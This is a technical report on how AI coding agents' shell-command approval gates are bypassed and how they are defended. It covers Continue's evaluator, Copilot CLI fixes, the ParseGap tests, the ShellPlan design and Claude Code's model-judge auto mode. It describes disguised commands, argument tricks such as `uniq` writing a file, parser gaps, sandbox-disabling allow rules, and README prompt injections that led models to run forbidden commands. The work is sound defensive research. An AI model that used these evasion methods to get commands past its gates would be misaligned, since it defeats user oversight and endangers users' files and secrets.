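Bash runs the same program for `date` and `"date"` because it removes the quotation marks, but a filter that looks for lines beginning with `date` matches only the first. A filter can avoid this mistake by parsing the command into the parts the shell will use and then applying its rules to those parts. Continue, an open-source coding agent, did this more thoroughly than the ten other agents in a 2026 survey. GitHub made a narrower repair of the same kind to Copilot CLI.

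### Eleven agents compared

In *GuardFall*, a study for the security firm Adversa AI, Ben Simon (2026) examined eleven popular open-source agents. Ben Simon located any code that checked each agent's shell commands, loaded it into a test program and gave it harmful commands written in unusual but valid ways. Ten of the eleven agents had a weakness that could let such a command reach the shell.

That total combines different problems, because only five of the ten had a text filter to bypass. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had none by default and relied on the user to approve commands. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a container, a disposable, isolated environment, but users could turn it off.

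Among the agents with filters, Hermes failed on all five kinds of disguise in the survey. Ben Simon gives counts for the other four:

| Agent | What its rules check | Evasive cases that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Raw text | 22 of 23 |
| OpenCode | Raw text of each part of a parsed command | 16 of 16 |
| Roo Code | Text rebuilt from the parsed words | 4 of 18 |
| Cline, allowlist and denylist | Text rebuilt from the parsed words | 2 of 13 |
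| Cline, denylist only | Text rebuilt from the parsed words | 8 of 13 |

OpenCode's result shows that a parser helps only if the rules use its output. The agent separated the commands but then matched its patterns against the original text of each one. Cline's two results come from the same parser and the same 13 cases, so the difference comes from the rules. The other agents' results come from different sets of cases, so small differences between them are unreliable.

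Even if a command can get past the filter, a model still has to write it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in Ben Simon's live tests, refused to write destructive commands when asked directly, but wrote the same commands when they appeared to be a routine part of a build file or a tool's documentation.

### Continue's five checks

Continue's evaluator can let a command run without asking, ask the user, or refuse. It examines each command in five steps. A harmless pipeline can serve as an example:

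```
grep "TODO" notes.txt | sort
```

This finds the lines in a file of notes that contain `TODO` and sorts them.

The evaluator starts by splitting the line into tokens, the words and operators that the shell would work with. Here they are `grep`, `TODO`, `notes.txt`, the pipe and `sort`. This step removes the quotation marks, so putting quotes in or around a program's name no longer hides it from the rules. Continue uses shell-quote, a JavaScript library that imitates a shell's rules, so the gate can still make mistakes wherever the library and Bash differ.

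The evaluator then looks for variables. The example has none, but if the file were `$HOME/notes.txt`, Continue would prompt the user regardless of which program the line started. It doesn't predict which options or extra words the variable might insert.

The next check concerns nested commands. Suppose the developer wants to find the current year in the notes:

```
grep "$(date +%Y)" notes.txt | sort
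```

Bash runs `date +%Y` first and inserts its output into the `grep` command. A filter that identifies only the outer programs would miss `date`. Continue extracts the nested command and judges it by the same rules. The verdict on the whole line can be no more permissive than the verdict on the nested command. If the nested command contains another, Continue repeats the process.

A gate can check whether a nested command is safe to run, but it usually can't predict what the command will print. This is a problem when the output supplies the name of the program to start. Ben Simon writes that Continue can work out the name when the nested command is an `echo`. With most other programs, a gate would have to run the nested command to find out.

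The evaluator also checks where each pipe ends. The example ends in `sort`, which treats its input as text to put in order. This pipeline ends in an interpreter, a program that runs its input as code:

```
cat count.py | python3
```

Continue would ask before running the command. It only needs to recognize the interpreter on the right of the pipe, so it would also ask about ClawHavoc's command for Macs, which the KTH hook misses.

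Continue would also ask about the official Rust installer, which the hook blocks outright. Neither Continue's check nor the hook covers a script that the agent saves with one command and runs with another.

Finally, the evaluator compares the tokens with a fixed list of destructive commands, such as formatting a disk or deleting system folders. It refuses any command that matches, even if the user's settings allow it. This catches plainly destructive commands that contain no variable, nested command or pipe. Because the check compares tokens, putting a system folder's name in quotation marks doesn't evade it. Nothing in the `TODO` pipeline matches, so it passes all five checks. The user's permission settings then determine whether it runs without asking for approval.

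This caution leads to more prompts. According to Ben Simon, a developer may have to confirm several harmless commands in a session because variables, dates in folder names and pipes into Python are all common. Developers who tire of the prompts are likely to turn them off.

Ben Simon estimates that an experienced engineer could copy the design in two days. The splitting, nested-command and pipe checks alone would close most of the gaps in the survey. Anthropic has published repeated advisories about parsing errors in Claude Code, which suggests that keeping a parser correct takes much longer than writing the first version.

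### What the tests covered

Ben Simon gave the evaluator 21 evasive commands, and it let none of them run without confirmation. It also caught all 12 commands in a separate set of plainly destructive ones.

A later live test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to drive the agent and a marker file to show whether a harmful command had taken effect. In the default mode, Continue refused or asked about all 24 commands, and the marker file stayed intact.

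An "ask" verdict counts as a success in these tests, but it protects the machine only if the user says no. People often approve requests, so some of these commands would probably run in ordinary use.

The first test was also small, with 21 commands. Ben Simon built them from five known kinds of disguise, most of which Continue's checks directly address, so they weren't a random sample of evasive commands. Even if they had been, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13 percent (at 95 percent confidence). In much larger tests later in the year, Li found that Continue's checker allowed between 2.5 and 6.1 percent of cases in four sets of attacks.

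Ben Simon lists two remaining gaps. Many ordinary programs become destructive with certain options, and commands can be nested inside quotation marks. The evidence for the second gap is mixed, because Continue evidently detected a nested `date` command inside double quotes in one of Ben Simon's own examples of an unnecessary prompt.

Quotation marks are easy to get wrong here because Bash has two kinds:

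```
echo '$(date)'
echo "$(date)"
```

The first line prints the characters `$(date)`. The second runs `date` and prints the result. In May 2026, *Fix terminal command substitution quote handling* (pragnyanramtha, 2026) proposed a change to Continue that would ignore nested commands in single quotes and keep checking those in double quotes. It would also check a less common kind of nested command that Bash treats as a file. The change would have closed gaps and removed some needless prompts, but it was still waiting for approval several days later.

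### Automatic mode drops the questions

Continue's extension for code editors always asks the user when the evaluator returns "ask". The command-line version has an automatic mode that runs these commands without asking. When Ben Simon repeated the live test in that mode, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run, and two of them changed the marker file. Continue refused the other six because they matched the fixed list.

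The parser worked equally well in both modes, but four of its five checks mostly return "ask", so automatic mode discarded most of what they found. Ben Simon recommends making the command-line version behave like the editor extension. Nobody can answer in an unattended run, so the tool would have to treat "ask" as "refuse". That would have stopped the 18 commands and any harmless command that contained a variable.

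Continue's *Tool Permissions*, a page of its documentation, states that automatic mode allows every tool and overrides all other settings, so a user who has excluded the shell tool loses that exclusion. The page is less reliable on headless mode, in which the agent runs without an interactive screen. It describes tools that need approval as unavailable there, and the shell tool needs approval by default. But NVD's *CVE-2026-76072 Detail*, a record from August 2026, describes the shell tool as allowed in headless mode, and Li's tests showed the same. A team that runs an agent unattended should test it with a harmless command that ought to need approval.

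The NVD record concerns the fixed list, which becomes the only barrier in both modes. According to NVD, the list protects some system folders but omits others, including the one that holds users' files on Linux. Ben Simon, however, reports that this folder is on the list. They may have examined different versions or different parts of the code.

The record also shows that one check can depend on another. The shell-quote library replaces a variable such as `$HOME` with an empty string. This does little harm in the default mode, because the evaluator treats an empty token as a sign of a variable and asks the user. Automatic mode skips that question, and the fixed list of dangerous paths is checked against the empty string. Nothing matches, and Bash then expands the variable to the real folder.

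VulnCheck's *Continue CLI through 1.5.47 Incomplete Destructive Command Denylist* rates the flaw's severity 8.3 out of 10 and credits George Chen with finding it. On November 21, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-76072* (2026) listed no fixed version and no known exploitation.

A repair from the original project looks unlikely. Cursor bought Continue in June 2026; Digital Today cites a report dated June 22, eight days before Adversa AI published its survey. Continue's code repository is read-only and no longer maintained after a final 2.0.0 release, according to a notice there. The code remains freely available, according to Continue's website, so other developers can reuse the evaluator. They will have to maintain it and decide what happens when it prompts a user and nobody is there to answer.

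### What Copilot CLI mistook for reading

Until March 2026, Copilot CLI could classify a command as read-only based on the program it named, even if the shell would run another command while preparing the arguments. RyotaK had found the same kind of mistake in how Claude Code handled `echo`.

The cause was a feature of Bash called parameter expansion, which can do more than insert a variable's value. This harmless line uses it to supply a default:

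```
echo "${EDITOR:-nano}"
```

It prints the name of the user's preferred text editor, or `nano` if the user hasn't set one. The default can itself be a nested command, which Bash then runs. Other forms change a variable, look up one variable through another, or run commands embedded in a stored value. GitHub's advisory for the flaw (CVE-2026-29783), *GHSA-g8r9-g2v8-jv6f* (2026), explains that an attacker could combine these forms to hide a command in the arguments of an apparently read-only one. GitHub rated the severity 7.5 out of 10.

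NVD lists versions through 0.0.422 as affected. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 0.0.423, released on March 6, with three layers of protection:

- The parser now looks inside parameter expansions for the dangerous forms and for nested commands. If it finds any, Copilot CLI no longer treats the command as read-only, so the command needs approval.
- The part of the program that runs commands blocks the dangerous forms in every permission mode, including the one that approves everything.
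- The model's standing instructions tell it to refuse to run such commands.

The first layer corrects the misreading. The second closes the gap that the tests exposed in Continue's automatic mode, because the block still applies when approvals are turned off. The third is the weakest, since an attacker who has already gotten the model to write a harmful command may also get it to ignore an instruction. It could still prevent some attempts without burdening the user.

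The advisory doesn't explain how the first two layers fit together. If Copilot CLI blocks a command in every mode, asking the user to approve it seems pointless. The release notes (GitHub, 2026) mention prompts for potentially dangerous expansions as well as "additional guardrails for malicious exploits", which suggests that the program requests approval for some forms and blocks others.

GitHub's repair is narrower than Continue's rule. Continue asks for approval when a command contains any variable, so it doesn't depend on a list of dangerous forms of expansion. Copilot CLI looks for particular forms, so it interrupts developers less often when they use ordinary variables. But if GitHub has overlooked a form, a command that uses it may again be treated as read-only. GitHub has published no figures on how many evasive commands the repaired check catches or how many harmless ones it stops,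 so nobody can directly compare the two designs.

### When the parser can't be sure

Some commands can't be interpreted with certainty before they run, and a gate needs a rule for those too. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) proposes holding approvals to a higher standard than refusals. A gate should approve only commands it can interpret exactly, but it can refuse a command on a broad reading that merely suggests danger. A mistake then usually means an extra prompt for the user. The rule is hard to follow consistently. Joshi built a harness, Crewroom, and found that it failed this item on the paper's checklist.

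*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) describes a stricter gate than Continue's. If a command contains a pipeline or a nested command whose actions the gate can't list in advance, the gate marks it undecidable. When commands are separated by semicolons or line breaks, the gate checks each in turn and refuses them all if any one fails. It would often mark a developer's safe commands undecidable, because even the harmless `TODO` search is a pipeline.

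PowerShell and Bash treat quotation marks differently, so a parser written for one can misread commands for the other. *Fix shell quote bypass in terminal permission system*, a repair to the code editor Zed, applies Bash-like rules to commands for every shell. According to its description, any mismatch will cause an unnecessary refusal, never a missed danger. That is the right way for a security check to fail, but the claim needs testing on each shell, since misreading a quotation mark could also hide a command from the check.

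### What parsing can't tell

Even a perfect parser identifies only the programs and arguments in a command. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes the parser in its kit for building agents as "a lightweight recognizer for shell command identifiers". This parser finds the names in a line so that the permission handler can compare them with its rules. Correctly identifying `sort` doesn't show whether an option will make it write a file.

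Rules for individual options aren't enough either, as the flaw involving hidden Git repositories in Copilot CLI showed. According to GitHub's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026), the hidden repository's settings could make an ordinary Git operation start a program the attacker chose. The text of the command could be identical in a safe project and a malicious one.

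## Running only the command that was checked: ParseGap and ShellPlan

The shell and the programs it starts can interpret a command differently from the gate that approved it. Li, of Fudan University in China, built a testing tool called ParseGap to find where this happens in eight coding agents. Li also designed ShellPlan, a gate that runs its own parsed version of a command and never starts a shell.

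Li counted 171 advisories about shell approval published over sixteen months, an average of more than ten a month. Of these, 113 concern OpenClaw, and the other 58 are spread over ten coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI. OpenClaw's larger share is poor evidence that it is weaker than the others, since advisories record only the flaws that someone looked for, found and published.

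### What counts as a violation

ParseGap compares a gate's decision with what the command actually does, because a command can look dangerous and do nothing, or look harmless and overwrite a file.

Let *s* be the text of a command and *σ* the state of the machine when it runs, meaning the project folder, the other files and the environment variables. *Eff*(*s*, *σ*) is the set of effects that follow when Bash runs *s* with no restrictions: the programs that start and the lasting changes to files. A policy divides effects into permitted and forbidden ones. The gate commits a violation if both of these lines are true:

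```
Eff(s, σ) contains at least one forbidden effect
the gate's decision on s is "allow"
```

If the gate asks the user, that isn't a violation, whatever the user then answers.

The main policy in the tests allowed the agent only to inspect the project. The agent could run 18 programs (such as `ls`, `head`, `sort` and `uniq`), six read-only Git commands, and limited forms of `find` and `sed`. The policy forbade making lasting changes to any file or starting any other program. Li wrote this policy in each product's own rules as closely as the product allowed.

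The definition excludes broken commands from the results. The largest of the six test sets contained 3,000 mutated commands, of which 2,685 did something forbidden when Bash ran them. ParseGap excluded the other 315. Across all six sets, 4,174 commands did something forbidden.

### How ParseGap tests a gate

ParseGap gives each command to the vendor's unmodified checker. It separately runs the same command in Bash, in a container with no network access and a fresh copy of the project each time. The Linux tool strace records every program that starts. ParseGap also compares hashes of the project's files from before and after the run, and checks two folders outside the project for changes.

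Without a network, no download can finish, but a command that starts a download tool still counts as a violation because the policy forbids starting that program. The results therefore cover download-and-run commands only up to the launch of the download tool, not what a server might send back.

The eight products were Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI, all in their November 2026 versions. Li left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated testing. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI are not among the eight, so the rates below don't apply to them.

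### A second file name

The program `uniq` removes repeated lines that stand next to each other. Here are two ways to use it:

```
uniq names.txt
uniq names.txt short.txt
```

According to the GNU manual page *uniq*, the first file name is the input and an optional second one is the output. The first command therefore prints the shortened list on the screen, while the second writes it to `short.txt`. The second command contains no options, quotation marks or additional command, so a filter that looks for those finds nothing.

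Li tested a version in which the output file was outside the project folder, and six of the eight gates allowed it. The other two, Mistral Vibe and Continue, prompted the user. Mistral Vibe did so because its file path check detected the outside location.

Each component worked as designed. The gates found an approved program name, Bash started the program with the words it was given, and `uniq` behaved as its manual describes.

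The test set built from such cases contained 55 commands, all using only programs the policy allowed. All eight checkers allowed some of them. Continue, the only agent that Adversa AI's earlier survey rated as defended by design, allowed 9. Mistral Vibe allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47. In 18 of the 55 cases, the approved program started another program, which is what an attacker needs for download-and-run. Mistral Vibe allowed 7 of those 18, and the six weaker checkers allowed between 8 and 16.

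Mistral Vibe's result shows that filters for individual options can be unreliable. Its developers had written guards for 15 programs in addition to the path check, but more than a third of the cases still got through. RyotaK found the same weakness in Claude Code's old filters.

### Disagreements about where a command ends

Parsing errors were a separate source of violations. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI were both affected by an error in tree-sitter-bash, a library they use to parse shell text into a tree. For one kind of two-line input, the library treated the second line as extra text belonging to the first command, while Bash ran it as a separate command. The second command was missing from the tree, so even deny rules written specifically against it could not match it. Li has withheld the exact input while the maintainers work on a fix.

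Better parsing did help. Of 405 unusual combinations of shell syntax, Roo Code and Qwen Code each allowed more than half and Cline allowed 44 percent, while the other five allowed 4 percent or less. But Gemini CLI, which allowed only 4 percent of these, allowed 41 of the 55 cases like the `uniq` one.

Some of Qwen Code's failures came from how it handled permissions, not from parsing. Its shell tool correctly detected nested commands and returned "ask", but a later step changed this to "allow" if the user had an allow rule for the outer command. Continue's automatic mode similarly discards the result of a correct detection.

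### An allow rule that removes the sandbox

In Codex, an allow rule that matched a command also switched off the sandbox for that command, even if the user had started Codex in read-only mode.

Li classifies this as a defect, but it is also documented behavior. OpenAI's *Rules* page lists "allow" as running the command "outside the sandbox without prompting". In an account of how its own engineers use Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that it allows common harmless commands this way so that Codex can do ordinary work quickly. Its examples include commands for looking up pull requests on GitHub and inspecting server clusters, both of which need a network connection.

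Running allowed commands outside the sandbox makes sense when they can't do their job inside it, but much less sense for `uniq`. When Codex's read-only sandbox ran the 55 utility cases, none made a lasting change to a file. With allow rules for the same programs, Codex's checker approved 39 of the 55 to run without the sandbox. A user who adds such a rule to avoid being asked may not realize that it also removes the sandbox, which is the stronger protection. Codex users can avoid this by writing narrow allow rules, and only for commands that have to leave the sandbox.

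### Live trials with two models

Li also ran the complete products with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In all 56 initial control runs, the products allowed the harmless commands and stopped the ones their rules named, so the gates were working.

Each model then made 33 attempts against seven products with restrictive rules. The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of GPT-5.6 Luna's attempts and 24 of the attempts by DeepSeek's model.

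The gates account for little of the difference. In six of the nine attempts that failed with DeepSeek's model, the model never called the shell. In two more, it wrapped the command inside another one that needed approval. A gate stopped the command as written only once, when Qwen Code detected that `sort` would write a file and treated it as an edit. The same check caused the single failure with GPT-5.6 Luna.

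Continue wasn't among those seven products. Its forbidden effects occurred in headless mode, so they are evidence about that mode's defaults, not about Continue's parser.

The prompts directly instructed the models to run the test commands, so these rates apply only once a model complies. A smaller trial put the instructions in a README instead. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack worked in all four OpenCode runs and all five Roo Code runs. With DeepSeek's model, it worked in two of four OpenCode runs and one of five Roo Code runs. These 18 runs confirm that instructions in a README can lead to a forbidden effect, but they are too few to establish how often real attacks would succeed.

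Li reported the new defects to the vendors on November 22, 2026, and gave them 90 days before publishing the details. Li also notified Roo Code, but Roo Code and Continue are no longer maintained, so an official fix for either is unlikely.

### How ShellPlan compiles a command

ShellPlan takes over the jobs of both the checker and the shell. It first compiles the command, which means translating the text into a structure called a plan. A plan is either one simple command or smaller plans joined by operators such as a semicolon or a pipe. For the second `uniq` command above, the plan contains this information:

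```
program:       uniq
words:         names.txt, short.txt
assignments:   none
redirections:  none
```

Assignments set environment variables for one command. Redirections send its output to a file or take its input from one.

The command must spell out the program's name, so neither a variable nor a nested command can choose which program starts. The remaining words may contain variables, wildcards and nested commands. Each nested command becomes a plan inside the larger one, and ShellPlan applies the same checks to it.

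ShellPlan supports only part of the Bash language. If a command uses an unsupported feature, such as `~` for the home folder, ShellPlan escalates the command without trying to interpret it.

### A positive list for each program

The next step is to compare the plan with a specification for each program. ShellPlan has specifications for 20 common utilities, which state which options and how many file names each utility may receive. The specification for `uniq` permits at most one file name, so `uniq names.txt` passes, but `uniq names.txt short.txt` goes to the user with a code for too many file names.

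As in Claude Code's repaired filters, an option that the author overlooks leads to a question for the user, not a silent approval.

One check of the text isn't enough, because a variable can change the number of words:

```
uniq $LIST
```

`uniq` gets one file name if `LIST` contains `names.txt`, but two if it contains `names.txt short.txt`, because Bash normally splits the value at the space. ShellPlan fills in the variable itself, then checks the result against the specification again just before the program starts.

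A list of options isn't enough for some programs, such as `sed`, whose editing instructions got past one of Claude Code's filters. ShellPlan tests these instructions in GNU `sed`'s restricted mode rather than trying to judge them itself. That mode rejects instructions to run commands or to read and write other files, and ShellPlan uses it for the real run too.

The flaw in Copilot CLI showed that running Git safely requires checking the project's settings as well as the command. Before running Git, ShellPlan reads the settings of the repository and any nested repositories, and continues only if every setting is on an approved list. It also refuses to run Git in the same pipeline as a program without a specification or a command that writes a file, because either could change the settings after the check.

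The program file must also be outside the project folder, so a malicious repository can't supply its own `uniq`. A command may set only environment variables that control language, time zone and display, which rules out the kind of variable used in the attack on Cursor.

### Starting programs without a shell

If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts each program through `execve`, the Linux system call that launches a program with a fixed list of words. It passes no text to Bash, so nothing parses the command a second time.

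Starting programs without a shell, as Trail of Bits advises, normally means giving up pipes and wildcards. ShellPlan keeps both by expanding the wildcards, connecting the pipes and opening the output files itself.

Under a read-only policy, a redirection can send output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. A policy that permits changes to the project allows some redirections to project files, but not to Git's own data. ShellPlan checks the location again as it opens the file, because another process could have replaced a folder with a link to somewhere else since the first check.

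ShellPlan never changes the operating system's sandbox. Its approval therefore can't remove a restriction, as an allow rule does in Codex.

Li names the gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* as the closest earlier design. It judges structured actions, such as deleting a particular file, which an agent can send directly, so there is no shell text to parse. In the paper's Linux tests, 25 of 65 commands had effects outside their limits without the gate, and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless commands. But today's coding agents write shell commands, which ShellPlan accepts as written.

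### What the two theorems promise

Li proves two theorems about ShellPlan.

The theorem on single interpretation is about which programs start. If ShellPlan can't compile a command, or the policy doesn't permit the plan, none of the command's programs start and none of its output files open. ShellPlan may run a few fixed, read-only checks, such as checks of Git's settings. If it approves the plan, every process it starts directly is either a program in that plan, after the final checks, or one of those fixed checks. It passes no part of the command's text to a shell.

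The proof is by induction on the plan's height, which is how deeply its commands are nested. One routine starts every program in a plan and always performs the final checks. A nested command is a smaller plan, so if the claim holds for smaller plans, it also holds for the larger plan that contains them.

This theorem doesn't guarantee that an approved command is harmless. It would still hold if ShellPlan approved the two-file `uniq` command and ran exactly that command, overwriting a file. An early prototype without the utility specifications behaved this way and let through 32 of the 55 utility cases.

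The theorem on effect containment closes that gap, but only for plans in which every program has a specification. For those plans, the only processes that can start are the approved programs, ShellPlan's own checks, and helpers named in trusted settings. Apart from any files those helpers write, the only files that can change are approved output files, temporary files that `sort` creates, and an index that Git refreshes when it reports on the project.

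It rests on two assumptions. One is that programs, settings and environment variables from outside the project are trustworthy. That assumption fails if, for example, an earlier attack has already changed the user's Git settings.

The other assumption is that each utility behaves as its specification predicts. Given approved options, it must write no unexpected file, start no unexpected program, and interpret the options the same way ShellPlan does. A mathematical proof can't establish this assumption, because it depends on how the actual programs behave. If the specification for `uniq` had overlooked the second file name, the theorem would still have held, but an approved `uniq` command could have written an unexpected file.

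Li tested parts of this assumption. ShellPlan matched the real programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value for all 1,213 options tested. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. In 765 runs with 85 approved Git settings, Git started no outside program. These tests used particular Linux versions of the utilities, so a team with other versions would need to repeat them.

### Results against attacks

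ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 commands in the six attack sets and none of the 207 effective commands that several models wrote to try to get past it.

The zeros are less surprising given how Li developed the gate. A line-by-line audit found 15 root causes of errors in one version, eight of them security problems. A second audit found 18 in the next version, six of them security problems. Li then froze the code and tested it. Because Li also assembled the attack sets, the results confirm that the gate handles the kinds of attack Li knew about. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* warns that a gate can pass a fixed set of cases because someone tuned its rules to them. In that paper, the tests missed four of 50 errors deliberately introduced into the gate's code.

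A benchmark with working agents gives a fairer comparison with other defenses. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones, first with no gate and then with three gates. One gate used Roo Code's checker. Another used a language model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, to decide whether to allow each command. All the gates had the same rules. Nobody was present to approve escalated commands, so they didn't run, but the agent could then try a different command.

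| Defense | Successful attacks (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Roo Code's checker stopped hardly any attacks and caused nine harmless tasks to fail. The model judge stopped most attacks and interfered less with harmless tasks than ShellPlan did, but it added about six seconds per task because each command had to go to a remote server and back. A different model, or one running locally, might change both accuracy and speed.

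Zero successful attacks in 90 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. In another 250 runs that focused on disguised commands, ShellPlan again stopped every attack, while 146 attacks succeeded without a gate.

### Who loses harmless work

The models completed 19 fewer harmless tasks with ShellPlan than with no gate. The six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks, down from all 60, and the four smaller models completed 18 of their 40, down from 33.

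The choice of tasks explains much of this. Six of the ten harmless tasks were ordinary development work, and the frontier models finished all of them. The other four were designed to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. ShellPlan escalated the first command in all 40 runs of these four tasks, and the agents completed 25 of the runs by rewriting the command or using another tool. These tasks account for 15 of the 19 losses. A capable model can usually find another way to write a command, while a small one often gives up or repeats itself until it runs out of turns.

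A separate set of ordinary commands allows a comparison with the vendors' checkers. Under the read-only policy, a good gate would allow all 161 read-only commands in the set and none of the other 316.

| Gate | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
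| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 37 | 2 |

Cline's figures come from its standard check, which Li didn't match to the policy. Among the others, the products that seldom interrupt the user allowed at least 12 commands that they should have referred to the user. ShellPlan interrupted less than the three strict products and allowed nothing it shouldn't have, probably because it can distinguish harmless uses of a program from harmful ones. A gate that can't do this must either allow every use of the program or refer every use to the user.

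### Why one workload came to a halt

Li also set a test plan in advance and then replayed commands from 60 recorded agent sessions. Forty-eight of the sessions came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs from open-source projects. ShellPlan allowed 343 of the 456 read-only steps in the 60 sessions, slightly more than Codex's checker did.

The other 12 sessions came from OpenHands, an open-source agent. ShellPlan allowed none of their 108 read-only steps. Every command in these sessions began by moving to the project's folder, in the manner of this harmless line:

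```
cd src && grep -rn "def" .
```

`cd` is a shell built-in that changes the current folder for the commands that follow. ShellPlan doesn't track that change, so it escalates the whole line. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* reports a similar limit in its gate, which can't carry information from one statement to the next.

`cd` and a missing specification for `nl`, a program that numbers lines, caused 90 percent of the unnecessary escalations across the 60 sessions. Li proposes to add support for both. Supporting `nl` should be easy. Tracking `cd` is riskier, because every decision about whether a file is inside the project depends on the current folder, and a tracking mistake could let a command write outside the project. Until someone does that work, a person using ShellPlan with OpenHands would have to approve nearly everything.

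Replacing the shell also creates a risk of different results. In the SWE-bench sessions, ShellPlan's output matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons. A larger collection of commands exposed an error:

```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world`, but ShellPlan prints only `test=` because it doesn't pass the piped text to the nested command. Nothing harmful happens, but an agent that relies on the output could draw a wrong conclusion. The shell has many such details, and ShellPlan's developers would have to reproduce each one they decide to support.

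### Inside Codex

To test whether an existing product could use ShellPlan, Li connected it to an unmodified copy of Codex as an external tool and disabled Codex's own shell. Five attacks that had worked against ordinary Codex failed against this setup. Li also had to turn off Codex's plugins, hooks and sub-agents. ShellPlan's processes ran outside Codex's sandbox, so a team using the same setup would need to put another sandbox around them.

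ShellPlan's gate also allowed only 2 of 20 ordinary shell commands that changed project files, even when the policy let the agent write to the project. An agent could do most of its editing with a separate editing tool, but commands that move, delete or generate files would still need approval.

In a stress test, ShellPlan tried to write a file 1,000 times while another process kept swapping the folder for a link to a location outside the project. No file ended up outside the project, but ShellPlan stopped with an unhandled error in 741 of the attempts. Stopping this way is safe, but the error would need to be fixed before people could depend on the tool. Li plans to release the code once the disclosure period ends.

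### Package scripts, test runners and secrets

The containment theorem doesn't cover programs that run a project's own code. If the user's policy allows it, ShellPlan can start `npm` or the Python test runner `pytest` without a shell, but it can't limit what the project's scripts do next. In the SWE-bench sessions, a policy that permitted `pytest` led to 44 forbidden effects among 398 approved steps, all from test runs and none from programs with a specification.

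How ShellPlan handles the README attack from the start of this reference depends on the command. ShellPlan escalates direct calls to Bash or Python, so a setup script would at least prompt a question. If the attacker hid the download in a test and the user had allowed test runs, ShellPlan would approve the command and the download would begin. Unlike Bash, ShellPlan would start exactly the program it approved, but that program would then run the attacker's code.

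The guarantees don't cover secrets either. The theorem limits which files a command can change, but not which files it can read, and Li's study excluded reads of files outside the project. `cat` with one file name fits its specification even if the file contains passwords.

ShellPlan also does not control what an agent's own software does before the model proposes a command. During the Codex test, Li found that Codex, when it started, checked the state of the Git repository. A setting in an untrusted repository could make that check run a program outside the sandbox before the model had received its first message.

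## A language model as judge of commands: Claude Code's auto mode

ShellPlan and the stricter vendor checkers escalate commands they can't settle by rule. Claude Code used to ask the user to decide such cases, but in auto mode a second language model decides most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for one subscription plan, and in August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans.

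### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Anthropic's case for auto mode begins with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, but it didn't explain how it had counted them, over what period or for which users. By August the rate was 97 percent.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 2 in 1,000 commands are harmful, a reviewer who reads every command and makes no mistakes will approve 99.8 percent of them. Anthropic points out that users are willing to say no, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. But people can reject a plan simply because they want the job done differently.

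Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people may be more careful on their own machines.

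Paying closer attention to approval prompts wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the prompts often leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script but not what it would do.

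According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users who turn them off aren't necessarily careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Which commands reach the judge

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It then lets read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder run without review. Nearly everything else, including other shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge.

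Auto mode suspends a user's broad allow rules for shells, interpreters and package runners such as `npm run`, so the judge also reviews the commands they cover. Auto mode identifies these rules using the incomplete list that Chen and Lin tested. Narrow rules still apply, so if a user has allowed `npm test`, a project's test script runs without review. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every shell allow rule but adds delay.

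The exemption for edits also leaves a gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8 percent were edits inside the project that the judge never reviewed. When a command-line program was missing, agents often edited the underlying files instead.

### What the judge reads

The judge receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, and the agent's tool calls except simple reads and searches. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't use them to persuade the judge to approve something. It also removes the output of tools, where an attacker's text would normally appear.

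Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to comply. The judge sees the command and the user's request but not the file, and nothing in the request calls for sending passwords anywhere.

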